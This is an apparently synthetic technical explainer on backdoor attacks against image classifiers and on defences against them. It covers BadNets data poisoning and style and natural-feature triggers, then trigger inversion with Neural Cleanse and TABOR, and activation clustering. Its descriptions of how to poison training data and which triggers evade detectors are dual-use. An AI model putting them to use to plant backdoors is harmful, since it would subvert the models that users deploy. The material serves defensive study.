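# Identifying backdoor triggers in image classifiers with style transfer and generative adversarial networks

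## Backdoor triggers, style transfer and generative adversarial networks

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a set of traffic signs. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in such a network. When a picture contains a particular feature, the trigger, the network outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance, the target class. It classifies all other pictures as its owner expects. Many papers use the term "trojan" instead, as did TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020.

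Backdoors are a risk because training a network is expensive, so users often pay a cloud service to do it or download a trained model and adapt it. Either way, a third party has had control of the training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, starts from the position of such a user, who has the model but usually cannot see its training data. If the model has a backdoor, one way to find the trigger is to synthesise images until one activates it.

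### How data poisoning plants a backdoor

Most later work builds on a demonstration by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) in *BadNets*. They started with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary convolutional network that classifies them with 99.5% accuracy. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. To plant it, they copied a random fraction of the training images, drew the trigger on each copy and gave it a false label. They added these copies, called poisoned images, to the training set and trained the network on the mixture without changing its architecture.

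Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write what the training then minimises as two sums:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. The first sum runs over clean images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and the second runs over poisoned images $\tilde{x}_j$ with the attacker's labels $\tilde{y}_j$. One set of weights can make both sums small with little trade-off, because the network can use the trigger to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones.

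Gu and colleagues ran the attack for all 90 ways of making a network mislabel one digit as another. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases slightly lower. On images with the trigger, at most 0.09% failed to get the attacker's label. A buyer who tests the network on held-out digits sees only the error on clean images. The experimenters had checked that the bottom right corner is dark in every clean digit, so no test image carries the trigger, and testing on more clean digits would not reveal the backdoor.

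A high attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class, would reveal the attack. Guo and colleagues compute this rate by adding the trigger to test images from every class except the target. A defender can't do the same because they don't know the trigger.

The same method worked on photographs of American traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a sticky note as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, they also found groups of neurons that became active only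 when the trigger was present. A backdoor that doesn't show up in the test score can therefore still be visible in feature space, the space of the network's internal activations.

"BadNets" has since become a generic name. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) use it for any attack whose trigger is a pattern of pixels, such as white or black ones, placed somewhere on the image. The attacks they compare poison between 0.5% and 50% of the training set. In their own experiments, with more than 11,000 backdoored models, the size of the trigger mattered more than the poisoning rate.

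### Patches, styles and ordinary objects

Patch triggers, such as a bright pixel or a sticky note, are small patterns that cover part of the image. Style triggers change the colours or textures of the whole image with a photo filter or style transfer. Natural-feature triggers are ordinary objects already in the photograph, so an attacker changes only the labels.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted four backdoors of each type in a single ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

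| Trigger type | Example | How they poisoned the data | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji → bullfrog | Pasted a 64×64-pixel patch into 1 in 3,000 images of 224×224 pixels | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | Elephant-skin texture → ice cream | Restyled 1 in 3,000 images | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork → cicada | Relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images that already showed the object | 30.8–42.8% |

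Together, the twelve backdoors reduce the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points. The natural-feature backdoors are by far the weakest, probably because forks vary between photographs while a pasted emoji stays nearly the same. Casper and colleagues still think they may be the most realistic of the three types. A network that learns to classify images containing forks as "cicada" is doing much the same thing as any ImageNet network that learns to associate forks with food.

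Some triggers also work only on images from one class, called the source class. Half of the patch and style backdoors in this experiment were of this kind. For example, the green star should make the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan without changing how it labels images of other classes. To limit the trigger to one class, the experimenters also added it to images of other classes and kept their true labels. A search that tests candidate triggers on the wrong source images will miss such a backdoor.

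### Detection, reconstruction and recognition

Papers in this field often speak of "finding" a backdoor, which can mean three different tasks. Detection is deciding whether a model has a backdoor, with a yes, a no or a score as the result. Reconstruction, usually called trigger inversion, is producing a change to the input that makes the model classify images as the target class. Recognition is when a person can tell from the reconstruction what the trigger is, such as a fork, a sepia tint or a yellow square.

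Detecting a backdoor, finding a trigger that works and identifying the attacker's trigger are separate tasks. Some of the TrojAI teams detected backdoors from weight statistics alone, without running any images through the model, but learned nothing about the trigger. Trigger inversion searches for any pattern that causes the misclassification, so the result may flip every prediction and still look like coloured static, or differ from the attacker's trigger. That can be enough for a defender who wants to retrain the backdoor away, but it is little use to someone who wants to know which road signs could activate it.

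Casper and colleagues judged tools by whether they helped people discover planted triggers. They separated tools that synthesise images from saliency tools, which highlight the pixels in an existing image that most influenced the output. Saliency tools can reveal a trigger only if the user already has a picture that contains it. Even with such pictures, most of the 16 saliency tools they tried struggled to mark the trigger patch better than a simple edge detector did.

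A defender's options depend on what they have access to. In what Guo and colleagues call the white-box case, the defender has the model's weights and can read internal activations and compute gradients. A gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the score of a chosen class, and most trigger inversion consists of following it. In the black-box case, the defender can only query the model and see its outputs. Clean data is a separate resource that provides images for testing candidate triggers and a baseline for normal activations. Someone who trained the model on collected data may also have the poisoned training set, which contains the trigger in falsely labeled images. A defender who monitors a running system may capture an attack image, which also contains the trigger. TrojAI concentrated on defenders with the model and no training data, so a method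 that needs the training set, even if it scores well, does not address that setting.

### How style transfer represents a style

Style transfer redraws one image with the textures and colours of another. An attacker can use it to plant a style trigger, and the way it represents style explains why such a trigger is hard to find.

Style transfer uses a network trained to recognise objects. Each layer applies a set of filters, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position in the image. Flattening each map into a row turns the output of a layer with $N$ filters and $M$ positions into a matrix $F$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) defines an image's content as the matrix $F$ from one of the higher layers. Two images have the same content if the same features appear in the same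 places, and the content loss is half the sum of the squared differences between their matrices.

For style they used a summary that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, had devised a year earlier. A texture looks alike wherever one samples it, so they wanted a description that ignores position. They multiplied each pair of rows position by position and added up the products:

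$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

The result is the Gram matrix, an $N \times N$ table with no column for position.

A layer with two filters and four positions shows the effect. Suppose the first filter's responses form the row (1, 0, 2, 1) and the second's form the row (0, 1, 1, 0). The dot product of the first row with itself is 1 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 6, and that of the second with itself is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The dot product of the two rows is 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, which comes entirely from the third position, the only one where both filters respond. Moving the third position to the front changes the rows to (2, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0), but the products are still 6, 2 and 2. Any reordering gives the same products if it is applied to both rows, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

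*Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) explains that each entry in a Gram matrix measures how often two features appear together. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) proves that matching two Gram matrices amounts to minimising a standard statistical distance between two sets of activations. In this view, style transfer treats each image as an unordered collection of feature responses and makes one collection resemble the other.

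To restyle a photograph, Gatys and colleagues start from random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent on

$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{content}} + \beta\, L_{\text{style}}$$

where $L_{\text{style}}$ adds up the squared differences between Gram matrices over several layers. Most of their pictures use a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ near 1/1,000. At 1/10,000 the painting's texture swallows the photograph, and at 1/10 the photograph hardly changes. There is usually no image that fits both terms perfectly, and they concede that content and style do not separate completely.

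The Gram matrix retains some information about position. Each filter covers a small region of the image, so the matrix preserves local structure, such as a spot or a brushstroke, and loses only the overall arrangement. Some filters also respond to the edges of the image. Gatys and colleagues noticed this when a yellow box from the corner of a source picture kept appearing near the same corner of their synthetic textures.

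Many methods of finding triggers look for a location, which a style mostly lacks. Neural Cleanse, the best-known of them, searches for the smallest patch that changes every prediction. If the trigger is a sepia tint, there is no small patch to find because the tint covers the whole image. The TrojAI evaluators built such triggers from photo filters, which Reese and colleagues say "challenge the localization assumption" behind many inversion and detection methods. Casper and colleagues had the same problem with TABOR, which is based on Neural Cleanse. For their style triggers, they had to use a mask over the whole image and loosen TABOR's penalties on size.

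### Generators, with and without a discriminator

Inversion in its simplest form adjusts the pixels of one candidate trigger. The alternative is to train a second network, a generator, that outputs candidates. The idea comes from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to produce realistic images. A GAN has two parts. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Training pulls a single quantity in opposite directions:

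$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Training alternates between updating the discriminator's weights to raise the adversarial objective, by better distinguishing real images $x$ from generated ones, and updating the generator's weights to lower it, by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 for every image. In practice, the generator may collapse and return nearly the same image for many different inputs $z$. This is a drawback for trigger inversion because a model may have several triggers and a collapsed generator will show only one.

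To look for a trigger, one can put the suspect classifier $f$ where the discriminator was and leave its weights fixed. The generator now outputs a patch or a change to the image, and its training minimises something of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\Big[L\big(f(x \oplus G(z)),\, t\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \lVert G(z) \rVert$$

where $x \oplus G(z)$ is an image with the generator's output applied, $t$ is the suspected target class, and the second term penalises large changes. Gradients pass through the classifier back to the generator, and only the generator learns. Strictly this is no longer a GAN, since there is no opponent that adapts, and the training is an ordinary minimisation. A designer can add a discriminator as an extra term to keep the output close to natural images, or put a diffusion model, which forms an image by removing noise step by step, in the generator's place.

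Casper and colleagues' earlier method optimised one adversarial patch at a time by altering a generator's internal activations. They later fine-tuned the generator itself, which takes extra training but gives the defender a distribution of candidate patches. This let them sample many patches quickly and screen them.

### Why a clean classifier also has "triggers"

The weakness of all these searches is that they nearly always succeed, whether or not there is a backdoor, because even a clean network can be made to misclassify an image by an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed after training. Such small changes can have a large effect largely because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose that a class score is just a weighted sum of them, that each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1. Shifting every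 value by 0.01, too little for most people to notice, with each shift matching the sign of its weight, raises the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. That would multiply the odds in favour of the class by roughly three million. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and move the score by about 0.04. A real network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes around a given image it often behaves enough like one that the gradient can be used to find the right signs.

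A single adversarial pattern can cause errors on many different images. Such universal perturbations were already known when Gu and colleagues distinguished adversarial inputs, which exploit bugs in models that have not been tampered with, from backdoors, which an attacker inserts. The distinction is sound, but an inversion method cannot determine a pattern's origin. It finds one pattern that sends many images to one class, which could be either a universal perturbation or a backdoor trigger.

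False alarms of this sort occurred throughout TrojAI. The evaluators trained their test models to resist adversarial examples so that planted triggers would stand out, but Reese and colleagues report that the false alarms persisted. The problem was worse in a round without this training, where the scanners repeatedly found what the teams called natural triggers, strong features of one class that push images of another class across the decision boundary. Ex-Ray, a method from Purdue University, filters out some of these. It first finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between images of two classes also swaps the network's answers. If a reconstructed trigger acts through largely the same neurons, Ex-Ray dismisses it as an ordinary difference between the classes. Adding this filter raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41%.

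Most methods restrict the search, for instance to small patches, on the assumption that a planted trigger should need less change than an accidental one. But a search for style triggers must be free to alter the whole image. With no other limit, it could replace every picture with a photograph of the target class, which would work as a "trigger" on any good classifier.

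## Neural Cleanse: searching for the smallest patch that changes every prediction

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) builds a complete detection method on the assumption that a planted trigger needs less change to an image than an accidental one. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier predict that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. Later methods have outperformed Neural Cleanse, but it remains a common baseline, for instance in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which looks for backdoors in CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

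Suppose that a yellow square of 16 pixels makes a network classify every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign. Changing 16 pixels is then enough to move any sign into that class. Nobody trained the network to have a similar shortcut into the "yield" class, so a single pattern that turns every sign into a yield sign should have to be larger. Wang and colleagues write this as

$$\delta_t \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t} \delta_i$$

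where $\delta_i$ is the smallest change that moves all images into class $i$, $t$ is the target class and $|T_t|$ is the size of the attacker's trigger. The left-hand inequality must hold if the trigger works on every image, because the trigger is itself a change that moves them all. The right-hand one is an assumption about the other classes, and when it is false the method has nothing to detect.

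### The mask, the pattern and the search

To search by gradient descent, Wang and colleagues needed a way of stamping a trigger on an image that varies smoothly with the trigger. They split the trigger into a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. For the pixel in row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$, the stamped image is

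$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Where the mask is 0, the picture is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces the picture. Values in between mix the two, so with a mask value of 0.5, a pixel of brightness 0.4 under a white pattern of brightness 1 becomes 0.7. The attacks that Wang and colleagues reproduced used only mask values of 0 and 1, but intermediate values let the search grow, shrink or move a patch in small steps.

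For a suspected target class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\, \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ assigns the stamped images to $y_t$. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, which here is the sum of its values. A solid 4×4 patch has a norm of 16. A pattern that covers a whole 32×32-pixel image at 9% opacity has a norm of 0.09 × 1,024, or about 92, even though a person might find it harder to see.

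The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too low, the search returns a needlessly large trigger, and if it is too high, the trigger is small but does not work. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger moves more than 99% of the clean images into the suspected class. Because the procedure forces a high success rate for any class, the evidence of a backdoor has to come from the size of the mask. *CLIP-Inspector* measured success rates above 99% for these reconstructed triggers in both clean and backdoored models.

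The defender doesn't know the target class, so they run the search once with each class as the target. For a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, this took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in total on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of classes by mask norm mostly settles after about ten steps of the search, so they could stop early, finish the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks, and use another 100 random classes to estimate the normal range. This cut the time to 1.3 hours and hardly changed the result.

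### Testing for an outlier

The loop produces one mask norm per class. To decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. They take the median of the norms, compute each norm's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of class $i$, with mask norm $n_i$, is

$$a_i = \frac{\lvert n_i - \operatorname{median}(n) \rvert}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

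The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes whose masks have norms of 95, 102, 88, 110, 97, 105, 91, 99, 100 and 20. The two middle values are 97 and 99, so the median is 98. The distances from it are 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 7, 1, 2 and 78, and their median is 5.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives a scaled MAD of about 8.15. The class at 20 has an index of 78/8.15, or about 9.6, and none of the others exceeds 1.5. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the class at 20 would be only 2.9 standard deviations away, because its extreme value lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation, while it has little effect on the median.

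Replacing 20 with 92, roughly the norm of the faint full-image pattern above, leaves the median at 98 and lowers the scaled MAD to about 7.4. The index of this class is then 6/7.4, or about 0.8, and the test flags nothing. The search may have found a trigger that works on every image, but its mask is no smaller than those for the clean classes.

### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They poisoned four themselves with the BadNets method, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. These four classified MNIST digits, German traffic signs (GTSRB), and faces from YouTube Face and PubFig. The other two were face recognisers from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which does not need the original training data. The attacker designs a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons, then retrains the network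 to link those neurons to the target class. One network's trigger was a square and the other's was a watermark of text and a symbol, each covering 7% of the image.

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. The method also identified the correct target class every time, but it flagged 23 uninfected classes in the YouTube Face network and one in the Trojan Square network. Wang and colleagues consider these extra flags useful warnings about vulnerable classes. Someone trying to find the attacker's intended trigger in the YouTube Face network would have 24 candidates to examine.

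The reconstructed triggers resembled the attacker's much more closely in some networks than in others. The last column below measures the overlap between the neurons that the two triggers activate. Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for each trigger, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Network | Classes | Mask norm, attacker's trigger | Mask norm, reconstruction | Neuron overlap |
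|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets networks, the reconstruction appeared in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. This is partly because the objective favours dropping any pixel that the network does not need. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the reconstruction differed from the original trigger in both position and appearance. It still activated the backdoor and identified the correct target class, but nobody could have recognised a watermark from it.

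The difference between the reconstructed trigger and the attacker's matters for repair. In the Trojan Square network, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. Its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. They had better results with "unlearning", which meant stamping the reconstructed trigger on some correctly labelled images and briefly retraining the network. This cut the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 6.7% or less in all six networks. The four BadNets networks needed the reconstructed trigger, because retraining on clean images alone left the attack's success rate above 93%. In the two Trojan Attack networks, clean images alone reduced it to 10.9% and 0%, so the success of unlearning there is weak evidence of the reconstructed trigger's quality.

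### What the search assumes

The outlier test only works if the trigger is small compared with the patterns that move images between clean classes. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs and found that the mask for the target class no longer stood out from the others once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The largest trigger they could detect covered 39% of the image on YouTube Face but only 18% on MNIST. They suggest that a network with more classes usually requires larger changes to make it misclassify images from all of them.

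The test also needs most classes to be clean, because the median has to describe a normal class. When more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign classes had separate backdoors, the anomaly index became unreliable. The search still found the right triggers, so a person looking through the reconstructions could have noticed them.

Neural Cleanse can miss triggers when several target the same class. Each search returns one mask, and the penalty on size discourages including a second trigger when one is enough. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares at different positions, all with the same target class, and recovered one per run. They had to repeat detection and unlearning three times to bring every trigger's success rate below 5%.

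A trigger that works on only one source class violates the assumption that a single pattern can change the prediction for every image to the target class. For such triggers, Neural Cleanse proposes a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, which worked for one such backdoor in MNIST. With 43 classes of traffic signs, this requires 1,806 searches instead of 43.

The stamping formula also assumes a fixed pattern, mixing every image with the same colours at the same positions. A sepia filter computes each new colour from the old one, so a dark pixel and a light pixel at the same position must change in different ways, and no single choice of $m$ and $\Delta$ reproduces this for all images. The search can at best find a brownish overlay with a similar effect. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues blame this assumption for the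 failure of earlier inversion methods on style triggers.

Finally, the defender needs clean, correctly labelled images to optimise on. Wang and colleagues mainly used the training images, but half of the test set gave similar results. A user who downloads only the model has neither the training images nor the test images.

### TABOR: more penalties and a different test

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, looked at what Neural Cleanse returns when it is wrong. They ran the search on traffic-sign classifiers and found that many false triggers were very large or consisted of scattered pixels. Others had a plausible size but covered the sign itself. Even when the search found the real trigger, the reconstruction often included extra pixels around it. They kept the mask and pattern and added four penalties to the misclassification loss:

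$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + R_{\text{size}} + R_{\text{scatter}} + R_{\text{block}} + R_{\text{overlay}}$$

The size penalty adds up the mask's values and their squares, and does the same for any colour in the pattern outside the mask. The scatter penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. Four solid pixels have the same L1 norm wherever they are, but a 2×2 block has eight edges with the empty mask around it and four isolated dots have sixteen, so the scatter penalty is twice as high for the dots.

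For the blocking penalty, Guo, Wang and colleagues black out the area under the mask and measure how badly the network classifies the image. The network should still recognise a speed-limit sign if the mask covers a corner, but if it covers the number, the network will probably fail and the penalty will be high. For the overlay penalty, they draw on work on explaining classifiers, which looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce the output. They show the network the trigger with no picture behind it and penalise the trigger if the output is not the target class.

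They also replace the mask norm in the MAD outlier test with a new score. This score combines the size and scatter of the trigger with how often it causes the misclassification, whether the network recovers when they cut the trigger out, and whether the important features alone produce the target class.

The published version, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020), is simpler. It keeps only the size penalty and adds a second search that prunes the mask to the pixels needed for the misclassification. Pruning removes little of a real trigger but tends to remove much of a false one, so the new score measures how much the mask shrank and how well the trigger works.

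For each of five datasets, they trained 20 networks with one backdoor each and varied the trigger's shape, size and position. The table below shows the number of networks in which each method flagged the correct target class, even if it also flagged other classes. The middle column is for Neural Cleanse's search combined with TABOR's outlier test. The last column shows the F1 score for the overlap between the masks of the reconstructed and original triggers, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect one.

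| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with TABOR's test | TABOR | Mean F1, Neural Cleanse / TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| GTSRB | 5 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.45 / 0.64 |
| ImageNet | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.11 / 0.42 |
| LFW (faces) | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.19 / 0.26 |
| YouTube Face | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.17 / 0.27 |

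Neural Cleanse found the target class in 54 of the 100 networks. TABOR found it in all 100, although in 11 of them it also flagged classes that were not targets. Changing only Neural Cleanse's outlier test raised its count to 82, so more than half of TABOR's improvement came from a better test rather than better triggers. The reconstructed triggers are still poor on large images and faces, with F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.42.

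The perfect score needs some caution because the 2019 version explicitly considers only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of an image, and its penalties are based on the same assumption. The experiments also included only one clean network per dataset. TABOR raised no false alarms on these five networks and Neural Cleanse raised two, but five networks are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The Neural Cleanse results on traffic signs are also hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, who detected white squares up to 14×14 pixels on the same dataset. In the 2019 experiments, Neural Cleanse often missed squares and logos in that size range.

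Guo, Wang and colleagues still found some triggers hard to reconstruct. When they planted two triggers for the same class, TABOR detected the backdoor but recovered only one of them. After they trained the network to unlearn the first trigger, a second run recovered the other in the traffic-sign network but not in the ImageNet network. In their 2026 report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues still list multiple triggers for one target class as a weakness of trigger inversion. TABOR also detected the Trojan Attack backdoors, but its reconstructions matched the original triggers less well than for BadNets. Guo, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated patterns of the Trojan Attack triggers.

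They concede that an attacker could evade the penalties with a very large trigger or one that covers the main object, but argue that a person or a second classifier checking the inputs would notice it. That may be true of a large black square, but a colour filter also covers the whole image, and the filtered image can pass for an ordinary photograph. As a fallback, they suggest dropping their penalties and using the Neural Cleanse search with their own outlier test, a combination that found 82 of the 100 backdoors. They leave irregular triggers such as watermarks to future work.

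## Activation clustering and Beatrix: finding poisoned images by their activations

Neural Cleanse and TABOR search for a trigger that the defender has never seen. A defender who has images containing the trigger can instead try to pick them out. Activation clustering does this for a training set, and Beatrix does it mainly for images sent to a running system. Both compare images in feature space, so they don't assume that the trigger is small or stays in one place.

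### How activation clustering works

Suppose a backdoored network labels stop signs with a yellow note as speed-limit signs. It gives a real speed-limit sign that label because it detects the features of such signs. In the poisoned image, it detects the features of a stop sign together with the note. The output is the same, but the activations behind it differ. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use this difference to find the poisoned images in four steps:

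1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned images.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer as one long vector.
3. Group the vectors by class and reduce each one to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of independent signals.
4. Split each class in two with k-means, which places two centres and assigns every vector to the nearer one, moving the centres until the groups settle.

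The third step is necessary because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Reducing the vectors to six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as reducing them to ten.

Guo and colleagues point out in their survey that k-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poisoned images. Chen and colleagues therefore tried three ways of judging whether the clusters indicate poisoning. The simplest compares cluster sizes, since clean classes tend to split fairly evenly while poisoned images form a smaller group. Another uses the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the other one and is high when the clusters are well separated.

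The third test, exclusionary reclassification, requires more computing. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network without it and classifies the removed images with that network. The new network has not learned the trigger, so it should recognise a poisoned stop sign as a stop sign. The score is the number of removed images that the new network assigns to their given label, divided by the number it assigns to the most common other label. A score below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned.

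Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to poisoned and clean versions of ten classes:

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Exclusionary reclassification score | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |

Only exclusionary reclassification leaves a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for automatic use. The two groups' silhouette scores overlap. The size test separates these ten classes by one percentage point, and it does so only because the attacker never poisoned more than about 30% of a class.

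### What it found

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues put a small pattern in the corner of some digits and labelled them as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 58.6%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method made no mistakes on American traffic signs with 15% or 33% poisoned, or on film reviews in which the trigger was a signature at the end of the text.

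Clustering might split a class with several natural subgroups along those subgroups instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones. "Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" tests this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The accuracy was still 99.9%. The paper's explanation is that the network never had to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8, but it did have to distinguish both from a 4. Poisoned images therefore stayed close to their source class in feature space.

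All of these attacks poisoned a substantial part of the target class. Chen and colleagues could not get the traffic-sign backdoor to work with 10% or less of the class poisoned, so their results provide little evidence about attacks that succeed with far fewer images.

The output is a list of suspect training images rather than a reconstructed trigger. This can make the trigger easier to identify, because the images contain the one the attacker actually used. When Chen and colleagues made a mosaic of one suspect cluster labelled "speed limit", it showed stop signs with notes stuck to them. The list also helps with repairing the network. Chen and colleagues relabelled the poisoned digits correctly and continued training on those images alone, which took 14 passes through the data, compared with 80 for training a new network on the full dataset. Test error on a mixture of clean and poisoned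 digits fell from more than 31% to at most 1.6% in every class.

### Finding poisoned images and inspecting a model

Activation clustering suits an organisation that collected its own training data from sources it doesn't fully trust. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the method needs no verified images. A buyer of a finished model usually has no access to the training set. Running activation clustering on the buyer's own clean images would not help, because none contains the trigger and so there is no poisoned group to separate.

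Beatrix needs access to the model's activations, a few clean images of each class and the images to be judged, but not the training set. Someone who buys a model can therefore use it, but it can't detect a backdoor until someone submits an image with the trigger. Neural Cleanse and the generator-based methods examine the model itself, so they can be used before deployment.

### When clusters merge and clean classes split

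Activation clustering can fail when the activations of poisoned images lie too close to those of clean ones, or when a clean class splits into two groups for reasons unrelated to an attack.

Some triggers hardly separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Guo and colleagues give the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Separation also depends on the layer. *FLARE* (2024) plots activations from shallow, middle and deep layers for several attacks with 10% of the images poisoned. When each class had the next one as its target, patch triggers separated the images in the shallow and middle layers, but the separation faded in deeper ones. Chen and colleagues had found the last hidden layer best with the same labelling scheme on MNIST, so their choice does not carry over to every network. *FLARE* also shows little separation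 in most layers for triggers that slightly warp the image.

The size test can fail even when the clusters are well separated. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) flagged the smaller cluster only if it held at most 35% of its class. On chest X-rays, this rule found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average at every poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, it found 91.6% with 1% of the training set poisoned, 96.0% with 5% and none with 10%, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images.

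The likely reason is that poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set moves 5,000 images into a target class that already has 5,000, so half of the class is poisoned and neither cluster looks like a minority. At 5%, the poisoned share is 2,500 out of 7,500, or 33%, just under the limit. Tamang did not check whether the hidden clusters matched the poisoned and clean images. If they did, exclusionary reclassification might have caught the attack, because it doesn't depend on cluster size.

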